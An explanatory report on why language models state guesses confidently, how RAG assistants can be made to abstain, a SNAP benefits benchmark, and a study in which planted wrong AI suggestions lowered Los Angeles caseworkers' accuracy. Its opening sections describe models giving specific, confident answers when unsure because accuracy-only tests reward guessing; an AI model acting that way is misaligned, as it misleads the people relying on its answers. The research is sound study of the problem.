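### Why a guess sounds like an answer

People often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models tend not to, because developers train and score them in ways that reward guessing. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

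Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors in a mixture that is half of each. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ, which pretraining tends to keep small, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match reality. For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model can only guess whether a date is right, so the share misclassified is close to one half and the error rate can approach 100%.

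In a simplified setting, a newly pretrained model's share of wrong answers is at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A shop's collection policy is similar, since general patterns in language don't reveal it.

Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular tests they examined. Under it, guessing earns more points on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, a model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions can expect 20 points if it guesses every time and gets none if it always abstains.

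Now suppose each wrong answer costs L points. With probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, the 100 guesses would earn 20 points and lose 80, for a total of −60. A penalty of 3 makes it worth answering only above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

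This scoring also favors specific answers. For a question about a date, "30 September" might earn the point, while "sometime in autumn" will not. A model that developers select for high scores will therefore tend to give specific answers, which sound confident. Adding a search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn the point when the search fails to find the answer.

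In a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 short factual questions to four newer models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, the score for always replying "I don't know". A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model got more than a quarter of the questions it answered wrong. The questions tested general knowledge rather than the contents of company documents, so the rates do not carry over to RAG assistants. The results do show that, in late 2025, telling these models to answer only when confident did not make them abstain often enough.

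*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, a 2025 review, argues that some hallucination is unavoidable because of flawed data and basic limits on what models can learn, and that scoring only amplifies it. It lists other causes of overconfidence, including training on human ratings that favour confident replies and the lack of a mechanism to separate ignorance from real ambiguity in the question. If the review is right, better tests would help less than Kalai and colleagues hope.

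OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it cannot answer. That is true in principle, but the model must first detect that it is likely to be wrong. The 2026 experiment does not settle the dispute. The four models remained overconfident after the prompt changed the scoring. This fits the objection, but it also fits the original argument, because the models' developers had trained them under the old scoring.

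The theory also has a gap that matters for service staff. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model guesses when it is unsure, but in the mower example the model has no reason to be unsure, because the passages contain a clear rule and the sum is easy. Even a model that always matched its tone to its confidence would therefore state a misapplied rule confidently. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of error leaves out cases that depend on facts missing from the question, such as a user who asks about phones and means landlines.

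### What it costs to make an assistant abstain

One remedy is to check whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question before the model responds. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro make this check, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. The simplest policy, abstaining whenever the check fails, would leave 55.4% of Musique questions unanswered. Gemini answered about half of those correctly, so the policy would lose correct answers to roughly 27% of all Musique questions. The loss would probably be smaller for questions about company rules, which a model is less likely to answer correctly without the relevant passage.

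A less strict version combines the sufficiency check with the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A small statistical model turns the two into a single score, and the assistant abstains when the score is below a threshold that the organisation sets. On HotpotQA, when Gemini answered about 70% of questions, its accuracy on those questions was more than 5 points higher with this method than with its confidence alone. The other 30% would go to a person. For Gemma on Musique, the check added nothing, because the model was wrong so often that its confidence already provided all the useful information.

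Training a model to say "I don't know" worked badly in one experiment. Joren and colleagues retrained Mistral on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 of them. On Musique, the retrained versions abstained on at most about 2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and answered about 75% wrongly, up from 59.4%. The researchers call for more work on the method. A result from one small model is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test any such retraining before relying on it.

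An assistant can also search again for the missing information. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that drafts an answer, compares the draft and the passages with the question, and identifies what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies and the search finds nothing on allergies, the system searches specifically for rashes and adverse reactions. It answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly, even with three irrelevant document collections mixed in.

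Google reported these figures for its own product, and they do not divide the remaining 9.9% into wrong answers and abstentions. The announcement also does not compare the method's speed with that of a single search, which matters when a customer is waiting. The method works best when the question lists what the answer needs. A question about a mower refund does not mention exceptions, so the check would have to look for them unprompted.

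Other methods try to predict whether passages or answers can be trusted. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) set a minimum similarity score using questions whose source document is known. They choose the score that 90% of the correct passages reach, and in live use they discard passages below it. Across 13 datasets, 61.4% to 97.9% of questions kept at least one passage, so an assistant that abstained on the rest would leave about 2% to 39% of questions unanswered.

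Discarding passages did not reliably improve the answers. A model judge's score for answer consistency rose from 53.0% to 59.5% on one set of expert questions, but fell from 78.4% to 69.2% on product manuals and from 59.7% to 49.5% on a set of financial questions. The method did worst where the search was already poor, because a high similarity score then does not indicate the right source. Even where the method works, its statistical guarantee covers only whether a passage comes from the right document. "Returns and refunds" is the right document for the mower, so the guarantee would hold even if the retrieved passages omitted the exception.

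Geissler and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether an answer is consistent. It uses the model's internal attention values, which show how much weight the model gives each passage. The classifier reached a detection rate of up to 77% on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. It needs access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually lack.

Asking the model twice requires no such access. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, each model wrote two independent answers, compared them, and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also the number of correct answers. The method is better suited to catching invented details, which tend to vary between attempts, than misapplied rules, because two attempts from the same incomplete passages will probably agree.

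The strictest option is to stop the model from writing answers at all. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for fields such as finance and healthcare in which people approve every answer in advance. The software finds the approved question closest to the customer's, and language models judge whether the two match. If they do, the customer gets the approved answer word for word; otherwise, the system gives a standard reply that it cannot help. The system cannot invent a policy, but it can still return the approved answer to a different question.

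Hong and colleagues tested whether models can tell when an approved answer doesn't fit a question, using 10,020 approved answers and 82,606 simulated questions. Half the questions had the same meaning as an approved question, and half were on the same topic but asked for something else. GPT-5 on its own wrongly accepted 61.3% of these mismatches. The team's best method, which combines the judgements of five small models and learns which to trust for which question, accepted 13.9%. When the models debated each case before deciding, the rate fell to 1.1%.

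In avoiding wrong answers, these methods also leave many answerable questions unanswered. The published precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision with the share of answerable questions that get an answer) imply that the best method answers about 56% of answerable questions and the debate method about 7%. A service team using the debate method would see very few wrong answers, but its staff would have to look up more than nine in ten of the answerable questions themselves. With the best method, they would look up about 44%, but about one in seven of the near-miss questions would still bring up an approved answer to something the customer did not ask.

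## Which food-benefit questions current models get wrong

The rules of a government benefit can fill thousands of pages, differ from place to place and change while people depend on them, whereas a shop can list its refund exceptions on one page.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps people on low incomes in the United States buy food. It paid out roughly $95 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. The federal government funds the benefits, and the states run the programme, except in ten states where counties or other local bodies run it. Income limits, work requirements and renewal dates vary, so a family may qualify in one state but not in another.

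A food-benefit question that sounds routine can be an edge case, because a caseworker may need to know the federal rule, the option her state has chosen, her own office's procedure and when any of these last changed. H.R. 1, a July 2025 law, began the biggest overhaul of food benefits since the 1990s, with wider work requirements and new restrictions on non-citizens.

### How Public Benefits Bench works

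Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests how well language models handle food-benefit questions. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published it in June 2026 with support from the Center for Civic Futures, which funds trials of new technology in public services. The full set has 459 scenarios covering every state, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. It has 2,931 grading criteria, or six to seven per scenario. SNAP policy experts validated the scenarios and the criteria. Vals AI bases its published scores on a random 230 of the scenarios, all of which the original models answered in each of four conditions.

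Each scenario has an opening question and some background. One client asks whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and the background covers the size of the bonus and how often the employer pays one. Vals AI ran the scenarios in two formats, each with and without web search. In one format, the model talks with a simulated client, played by GPT-5.5, who can supply these facts. In the other, it has to answer the opening question straight away. Claude Opus 4.7 then checked the replies against the criteria.

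| What the model could do | June 2026 version, 13 models | Version 1.1, 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither search nor converse | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Search the web | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Converse with the client | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| Both | 56.3% | 58.4% |

These percentages are the share of grading criteria that the replies met. Vals AI described the June leader's 71.7% as the share of questions it answered correctly, but those two shares can differ widely. If a model had an independent 77% chance of meeting each of six criteria, it would meet all six on about 21% of questions (0.77⁶ ≈ 0.21). The real figure is probably higher, because a model that understands a question tends to meet several of its criteria together. A missed criterion is also often an omission rather than a false statement, and some omissions matter little.

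The grading is also approximate. Vals AI compared the judge's grades with those of SNAP experts on 124 criteria, and they agreed on 80.6%. When they disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. It failed 15 criteria that the experts passed and passed 7 that the experts failed. The scores may therefore be a few points too low.

As of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90% and a model called Wonder Full with 73.75%. All three could search and converse, the only condition in which Vals AI tests newer models. In late November, Claude Opus 5 was still first on *Vals Public Sector*, Vals AI's overview of its government work. Claude models held four of the top five places, and the judge is also a Claude model. Vals AI tested four candidate judges on 20 answers from GPT-5.5, and they agreed with the experts about equally often. Because none of those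 answers came from a Claude model, the test could not show whether the judge favours Claude models.

Not counting the client's turns, the leading model spent an average of 30 minutes on each question, which is too long for a caseworker to keep a client on the phone. Gemini 3.8 Flash took a little over three minutes but scored 65.29%, so a service team that needs quick answers would have to accept a lower score than the leading model's.

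### Why a conversation helped more than a search

In version 1.1, conversation raised the average by 24.5 points and search raised it by 4.5. The most likely reason is that a search can find Indiana's rule on bonuses but not the size of the client's bonus. Without a conversation to supply that detail, a model has to cover every possibility or assume one. The same problem arises when an assistant has not been told whether a mower runs on petrol. Vals AI compares the conversation to a SNAP interview, and reports that people who run the programme consider a well-conducted interview the best way to reduce errors.

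However, the one full conversation that Vals AI published suggests that some of the gain may also come from a client who knew what to ask. The tested model asked no questions, while the simulated client asked five sets of follow-up questions and had instructions that included points a good answer should make. Because the judge received the whole conversation, every extra turn gave the model another chance to make those points. One example cannot show how common this was. A caseworker who knows SNAP well could prompt an assistant in the same way, but a newcomer would find it harder.

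The size of the gain is also uncertain. In the June version, conversation added 7.1 points and search 6.6, which is nearly the same. The June averages include one more model, Claude Fable 5, but that explains little of the shift, since the other twelve still averaged about 41% with neither aid, compared with 28% in version 1.1. Vals AI gave no reason for the shift, but both versions use 230 test questions and report the same total number of criteria, so it probably changed how it ran or graded the test. Conversation added more than search in both versions, but only in version 1.1 was its gain several times as large.

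Search made two models slightly worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 34.7% to 32.1% when it had to answer at once, and from 57.2% to 53.8% in conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast lost between one and two points in each case. These differences are small, but they fit the earlier finding that an unhelpful passage can make a model less likely to abstain. More searching did not bring better answers either. In the condition with both aids, Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1%.

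### Unpublished procedures, new laws and interacting rules

The SNAP experts who reviewed the results identified three kinds of question that models often got wrong. One kind depends on unpublished local procedures. In the conversation that Vals AI released, for example, a client in Missouri has lost eligibility and wants to know how long the remaining money will stay on her EBT card, the payment card that holds SNAP benefits.

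Under federal rules, states remove unused benefits after 274 days, or about nine months. A state can count from the client's last use of the account or from each deposit. According to the experts' criteria, Missouri counts from the deposit. The model could not find this because the state's public pages did not mention it and its policy memos required a password. The model's answer described both methods, identified Missouri's choice as unknown, and advised the client to spend each deposit within nine months.

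The reply met only three of the five criteria, but a client who followed its advice would lose nothing. The model described counting from the last use as the long-standing method in most states. Under that method, any purchase restarts the clock. If the model had confidently given only this rule, a client might have bought a loaf of bread every few months to protect her balance and still lost her older deposits, because the rule applies in other states but not in hers.

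There is less evidence than the example suggests that unpublished procedure lowers scores in general. Vals AI says models typically have trouble with card replacement and missed interviews, but questions about EBT cards averaged 60.3% and questions about interviews 59.9%, both slightly above the overall 58.4%. States where counties or districts run SNAP had a median score of 57.9%, close to the 59.9% for the others. Vals AI suggests that large county-run states such as California may be well represented in the models' training text, which could hide the effect of local variation. The experts' judgement therefore rests more on reading individual answers than on these averages.

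Recent rule changes cause a different kind of error. Suppose a 62-year-old who lives alone and has no job asks whether she must work to keep her benefits. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* points out that two rules apply, with different age limits. The general work requirements exempt people aged 60 and over. A separate time limit for adults who are able to work and have no dependants now applies through age 64, up from 54 before the 2025 law. It generally limits people who work too few hours to three months of benefits in three years.

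An assistant will tell her that she is exempt if it finds only the general rule, or if it finds both rules in an old manual. She could then lose her benefits a few months later, unless another exemption covers her. The answer to the Missouri question also depends on the date. According to documents that the model cited, the US Department of Agriculture urged states in November 2025 to count from the deposit, and Louisiana was due to switch on 14 June 2026, which would have made earlier advice there wrong.

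Models handled some new rules better than others. They averaged 59.6% on questions about work requirements, about the same as on the whole test, but 51.7% on those about citizenship and immigration status. Vals AI suspects the models had seen more public discussion of the work rules. That is plausible, but only six questions covered immigration status.

A third group of questions requires applying several rules at once. All Tech Is Human gives the example of a family of four that pays for child care and lives in a state whose waiver loosens the usual income limit. The figures below are invented and rounded, and leave out housing costs, but the steps follow SNAP's method.

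The parents earn $4,000 a month and pay $900 for child care. The ordinary income limit is $3,500, but their state's waiver raises it to $5,400, so they can apply. The caseworker subtracts 20% of their earnings ($800), a standard deduction of $200 and the child care, which leaves $2,100. Under SNAP rules, the family should spend 30% of that, or $630, on food. If the maximum benefit is $1,000, the family receives $370 a month.

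A model that leaves out the child care would calculate $100, and one that leaves out the waiver would advise the family not to apply. Either answer would come with plausible arithmetic and could cite a real SNAP rule, so a caseworker would have to notice what was missing to catch the error.

Income questions were also a weak spot for older models. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o in 2024 on SNAP and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. One prompt asked whether someone in Alaska with a gross monthly income of $1,975 and a net income of $1,760 could get SNAP. Questions of this type scored 3.8 out of 5 for current, state-specific information, the lowest of any type. Across all question types, replies scored 4.0 to 5.0 for relevance but only 2.0 to 3.1 for completeness. The two people who scored the replies were not experts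 in the states' policies, and the models are long out of date. Still, the gap between relevance and completeness is consistent with the problem of harmful omissions.

Vals AI's scores by topic should also be read with caution, because the highest and lowest rest on very few questions. Certification periods (how long a family can receive benefits before renewing) scored 86.1% on two questions, and denials scored 41.2% on three. In the June version, certification periods scored 66.7%, also on two questions. Five questions are too few to justify letting an assistant answer questions about certification periods while blocking those about denials. Scores were closer, between 54.8% and 60.3%, on the four topics with at least 20 questions each: income (43), work requirements (33), household composition (22) and EBT cards (20). Income and household composition scored lowest of the four, which gives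 modest support to the experts' point about interacting rules.

### What an agency's own documents would change

Public Benefits Bench tests general-purpose models that search the public web. Its scores do not measure the assistants that agencies give caseworkers, because those assistants can search internal manuals, policy notices and training material. The scores also do not show what a caseworker would do with a wrong suggestion. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with caseworkers in Los Angeles.

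Internal documents could fix the Missouri error most easily, because a single line in a manual would settle how the state counts the 274 days. They could also help with rescheduling a missed interview, but only if the office has written its procedure down rather than leaving caseworkers to learn it from one another.

Access to an agency's internal notices only partly solves the problem of recent rule changes. An agency may know about a new age limit weeks before its public website shows it, so an assistant that searches those notices would benefit. But the same collection may contain the old manual, which someone has to remove or label as outdated. A law can also take effect before the agency issues guidance, and until the guidance is issued, even the newest internal document is wrong.

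Better documents would help least with questions that depend on the client's circumstances or on several rules. No manual lists how much this family pays for child care. Even if the waiver and the deduction are both in the knowledge base, a search can return one without the other, as it returned the shop's refund rule without the exception for petrol machines. An assistant could ask for the missing facts and pass them to ordinary benefits software for the calculation, but that software would still need current rules.

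Vals AI's leaderboard suggests that both data and model ability matter, although Vals AI itself argues that the obstacle is data rather than ability. Models with access to the same public web scored from 41% to 77%. The best of the original twelve models scored 68.1% in version 1.1, and newer models have since passed that score without using a state's internal manuals. A narrow assistant for one state may well do better. Vals AI recommends building such tools and testing them on real clients' questions, but it leaves the effect of trusted official documents to future research.

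Code for America (2026), a non-profit that helps governments improve digital services, announced in May that it would work with Anthropic to build tools for SNAP caseworkers using Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The tools will answer policy questions, among other tasks, according to StateScoop's *Code For America partners with Anthropic on AI tools for SNAP caseworkers* (2026). Public Benefits Bench cannot show how accurate those answers will be.

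### How often staff give wrong answers themselves

Caseworkers make mistakes too, so an assistant that meets 77% of the criteria may be less unsafe than it sounds. Staff mistakes are rarely measured, but auditors in Canada did so by phoning the tax authority and checking what its staff told them.

For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 calls between February and May 2025. They asked general questions about individual taxes, benefits and business taxes that didn't require access to a caller's account. They also assessed 153 recordings of real calls, 51 from each of the three areas.

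| Subject | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The widely reported 17% does not describe the average call, since only about a fifth of the calls that staff answer are general. Many of the others concern an error code or the progress of an application, and in the recordings staff handled account questions about individual taxes and benefits well. Staff also did better on the recorded general questions than on the auditors' own, but the percentages for the recorded ones are probably based on only around ten calls in each area. The auditors' questions may also have been harder than the usual ones. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public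 Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing, accepts the findings but adds that they need some nuance.

The auditors also put six questions to Charlie, the agency's public chatbot, and it answered two correctly. Other AI tools open to the public got five of the six right. Results from six questions are only suggestive. Charlie also worked differently from the models in the SNAP test. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) describes it as rule-based rather than generative. The agency had a separate generative chatbot, which it planned to expand from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000 by early November 2025.

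These figures cannot be compared directly with the SNAP scores. The two tests cover different programmes in different countries, and they count success differently. A SNAP reply that meets five of seven criteria contributes a score of 71% to the average, but the auditors would probably have marked a reply with two important gaps as incomplete. Auditors graded the Canadian answers, while a language model graded the American ones. The time taken also differed, with Canadian staff spending about 17 minutes on each of the auditors' general calls, including nearly five with the caller on hold, often while staff looked something up. A fair comparison would give staff with and without an assistant the same questions and time, and grade both groups by the same criteria.

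The audit shows that an agency can overlook wrong answers from people as easily as from software. The Canada Revenue Agency had reported accuracy and call quality above 87% since 2019, based on evaluators' reviews of recorded calls. In one case the Office of the Auditor General of Canada reviewed, the evaluator had checked one answer and marked the call accurate, although the other answers were wrong. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of a staff member's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. The agency spent more than 130,000 hours on evaluations in 2024–25, but these led to only 2,200 hours of coaching, feedback or training, less than half an hour per person. When evaluators noticed that a caller had received wrong information, the auditors found no sign that anyone had corrected it.

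## How wrong suggestions changed caseworkers' answers in Los Angeles

To measure how an assistant affects staff accuracy, Gosciak and colleagues put the same questions to caseworkers with and without one. The study involved 125 caseworkers, ran between May and July 2025, and was published in March 2026. The researchers decided in advance how often the assistant would be wrong, so they could measure how much correct suggestions raised accuracy and how much wrong ones lowered it.

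The caseworkers came from more than 30 nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP, which California calls CalFresh. Government eligibility workers decide who gets it, and they have more training on SNAP and fewer other programmes to cover. A nonprofit caseworker may have to guide clients through a dozen or more programmes, so even an experienced one is usually a generalist. The participants had about four years' experience on average.

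### A test with planted errors

The researchers began with federal records of mistakes that government offices made in SNAP cases from 2017 to 2022, such as leaving out income or misapplying a deduction. They used GPT-4 to turn the common mistakes into multiple-choice questions. Former state auditors of SNAP cases revised the questions, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. The experiment used 89 of the resulting 770 questions. Each caseworker answered 45, choosing from four or five options. A card above each question gave the client's age, gender, citizenship, disability status and type of employment.

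Thirty-one caseworkers saw only the card and the question. The other 94 also saw a suggestion, which appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared every suggestion beforehand by having GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answer the questions repeatedly. The models' instructions came from a real assistant built by Nava, a company that develops technology for public services and employs one of the study's five authors. The researchers then worked with SNAP experts to pick the most helpful correct answer to each question and, if the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. They found usable wrong answers for 35 of the 89 questions.

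The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at one of ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%, by replacing correct suggestions with wrong ones. They assigned each caseworker a level at random, with higher accuracy levels more likely. The findings should stay relevant for longer than those from a test of one product, because they do not depend on how accurate models were in 2025. However, newer models may write more convincing wrong answers, which could affect caseworkers differently.

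None of the suggestions cited a source, and the researchers asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other tools, so caseworkers could check a suggestion only against their own knowledge. These conditions are close to a phone call with no time to look anything up. They differ from the caseworkers' normal work, in which about 63% use Google at least once a day to answer clients' questions.

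### Scores with better and worse assistants

| Assistant's accuracy | Caseworkers | Assistant's average accuracy | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Low (53–73%) | 26 | 63% | 57.1% |
| Medium (80–93%) | 17 | 87% | 73.2% |
| High (96–100%) | 51 | 98% | 76.3% |

(The study does not print the averages in the third column, but they follow from the number of caseworkers at each level.)

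The unaided score of 49% was well above the 20% to 25% that guessing would have produced, even though the questions came from mistakes that better-trained government staff had made. The caseworkers thought that about half the questions resembled situations they meet in their daily work. The score is therefore a poor measure of how often they mislead clients in an ordinary week.

Every group with an assistant outscored the group without one, by 21 points on average. The average was this high in large part because more than half of the assisted caseworkers had an assistant that made at most two errors. The length of the test probably raised it too, because unaided caseworkers did worse as the test went on, while assisted ones improved slightly. Based on the study's regression, the gap grew from about 13 points at the first question to about 30 at the last. Few caseworkers answer 45 policy questions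 in a row, so the gap at the start may be closer to the benefit on a normal day.

### The same questions with correct and wrong suggestions

To isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked only at the 35 questions that sometimes came with one. They sorted these questions by difficulty, based on how well the unaided group had answered them.

| Difficulty | Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
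|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.8% | 18.5% |

On easy questions, three in four caseworkers could find the right answer alone, but only three in ten found it after reading a wrong suggestion. Many of them must have known enough to answer correctly but accepted the wrong suggestion instead. This kind of over-reliance is especially damaging because the organisation would have done better to show them no suggestion.

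Wrong suggestions lowered scores much less on hard questions, from 22% to 13%. Caseworkers' unaided score on these questions was already no better than guessing, so it had little room to fall. The test may understate the harm, however, because participants had to choose an option. A real caseworker who knows she can't answer a question can promise to call back or ask a colleague, but a plausible wrong suggestion may persuade her that she doesn't need to.

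Three questions appeared in all four versions of the test, with the same client card each time, so everyone in the unaided group answered them. On these questions, caseworkers scored 58% without a suggestion, 82% with a correct one and 25% with a wrong one. Differences in which questions people got therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

The experiment also included four questions whose answers depended on the client card. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment when the office works out her benefit. She can if she is 60 or over or receives disability benefits, but not if she is a working-age adult without a disability. A suggestion that is right for one client therefore misapplies the rule to the other, and its wording doesn't reveal the error.

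Caseworkers did worse in every condition on the four questions whose answer depended on the client. They answered 33% correctly on their own, 68% with a correct suggestion and 7% with a wrong one, even though the facts needed to reject the wrong suggestion were on the screen directly above it. On the other questions, they scored 20% with a wrong suggestion. Four questions are too few for a precise estimate, but they are the experiment's closest match to the edge cases that cause trouble in customer service.

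### How accurate an assistant has to be

Gosciak and colleagues do not calculate the accuracy at which an assistant starts to do more good than harm, but their results make it possible to estimate. Suppose a correct suggestion raises the staff's score by G points, a wrong one lowers it by L points, and the assistant is right with probability a. The average change is

aG − (1 − a)L,

which is above zero only if

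a > L / (G + L).

On easy questions, G is 85.4 − 75.0 = 10.4 points and L is 75.0 − 29.7 = 45.3 points, so the break-even accuracy is 45.3 / 55.7, or about 81%. The same calculation gives about 56% for medium questions (31.7 / 56.9) and 17% for hard ones (9.2 / 54.5).

An assistant that is right 76% of the time at every level of difficulty would add about 32 correct answers per 100 hard questions and remove about 3 per 100 easy ones. An organisation that knows only its assistant's overall accuracy cannot tell whether the assistant is making staff worse at the questions they used to handle well. To find out, it would have to measure the assistant separately on those questions.

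The 81% is rough because only four of the questions were easy. In the study's main regression, the gain from a correct suggestion on those four was also not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the true gain were zero, only a perfect assistant would avoid doing harm on easy questions. If it were about 23 points, the top of the plausible range, an accuracy of roughly two-thirds would be enough. Including only participants who passed an attention check changes the results little, to 86%, 55% and 16%.

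The way the researchers labelled questions also introduces a bias. They used the unaided group's answers, about 16 per question on average, both to decide which questions were easy and to measure the unaided score. A question could look easy partly because a few people guessed well, which inflates the unaided score on easy questions. The true break-even for easy questions is therefore probably somewhat below 81%. The bias is reversed for hard questions, so the true break-even there is probably above 17%.

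The calculation also assumes that all wrong answers are equally harmful, that the assistant never abstains, and that G and L stay the same regardless of the assistant's accuracy. The last assumption fits the data, since the assistant's overall accuracy had almost no effect on people's answers once the researchers accounted for the suggestion each person saw. The first is harder to defend, because wrongly telling a family that it does not qualify for food benefits can leave it without help for months, while a mistake about which form to use may waste an afternoon.

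An assistant may also do less damage on easy questions in everyday use than the suggestions did in the experiment, because staff seldom look up what they already know. The experiment showed a suggestion next to every question, whether or not the caseworker wanted one. Its results therefore apply better to assistants that follow a conversation and offer replies unprompted, as some call-centre products do, than to those that wait for a caseworker to type a question.

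### Why caseworkers could not tell

At the end of the test, participants estimated, on average, that 76% of the suggestions had been correct. The correlation between their estimates and their assistants' actual accuracy was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. People whose assistant got almost half the questions wrong rated it about as highly as people whose assistant was nearly perfect. More than half the assistants were between 96% and 100% accurate, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, but it is unlikely to explain one this close to zero.

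Caseworkers reported using about 70% of the suggestions. The rate at which their actual answers agreed with the suggestions did not differ significantly between good and bad assistants, or between the beginning and end of the test. Past agreement was a much better predictor of whether a caseworker would follow the next suggestion. For each additional percentage point of earlier agreement, a caseworker was about 0.7 points more likely to follow it. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that people mostly acted on a general tendency to agree or disagree instead of judging each suggestion on its merits.

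There is only weak evidence that carelessness explains these errors. Halfway through, the researchers inserted an attention check that told participants to pick an option they would not otherwise choose, and about 37% failed it. But those who passed were no better at resisting wrong suggestions on easy questions, where their score fell from 79% to 24%. People with an assistant also took about as long over each question as those without one (medians of 37 and 38 seconds), so they seem neither to have clicked through the suggestions unread nor to have spent extra time checking them.

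A more likely reason is that the caseworkers had little to help them judge the suggestions. The suggestions contained no sources, and the researchers had deliberately selected the most plausible errors. The researchers also describe no feedback during the test that would have exposed a poor assistant. In the nearly perfect conditions, the errors also came late. A caseworker whose assistant made one error saw it at question 43 or 44, after more than 40 correct suggestions.

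Among caseworkers with an assistant, those with more experience did not clearly score higher. Each additional year in the job was associated with a score about 0.4 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This does not prove that experts are equally easy to mislead, because the regression covers the whole test rather than only the questions with wrong suggestions, half of the participants had three years' experience or less, and few were SNAP specialists. Still, the result suggests that managers should not rely on a few years of general casework as a safeguard against wrong suggestions.

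Caseworkers who thought the assistant was more accurate scored higher themselves. For every 10 points higher they estimated its accuracy, their own score was nearly 3 points higher, after accounting for its actual accuracy. The questions were so hard that almost all the assistants were more accurate than unaided caseworkers, so trusting them usually helped, even when caseworkers did so without question.

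### Good advice that went unused

The same caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions, which is called under-reliance. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct scored 65%, compared with 22% for colleagues who had no suggestions. They could have scored 100% by copying every suggestion, so they rejected about a third of the correct answers they were shown.

Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall the "AI underreliance plateau". Caseworkers' scores rose with the assistant's accuracy up to about 80%, then began to level off. Between the medium and high groups, average assistant accuracy increased by 11 points, but the caseworkers' average score increased by only 3. Among participants who passed the attention check, the score increased by half a point. The shape of the curve is uncertain because only 17 people had an assistant that was between 80% and 93% accurate.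 The shortfall at the highest accuracy levels is much better established, since 51 people had an assistant that was right at least 96% of the time.

Raising an assistant's accuracy from 90% to 98% may therefore change little in what clients hear. Testing the software alone would not reveal this, nor would a forecast based on the assumption that staff pass on every correct answer.

How the two problems compare depends on the assistant's accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 85 correct suggestions and 15 wrong ones. Based on the averages for the 35 questions, staff would fail to use about 23 of the correct suggestions. The wrong ones would lead staff to answer about 3 questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right, because they would have got most of those 15 questions wrong anyway. On easy questions the two figures are closer, at about 12 and 7. These calculations support the researchers'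 view that unused good advice becomes the larger problem as assistants improve.

However, the two problems differ in the harm they cause, so counting answers is not enough to decide which deserves more attention. If a caseworker rejects a correct suggestion, the client is often no worse off than before the organisation bought the assistant, but if she follows a wrong one on an easy question, the assistant has caused the harm. An assistant can also give the same wrong answer to everybody who asks, while the mistakes staff make on their own are more varied.

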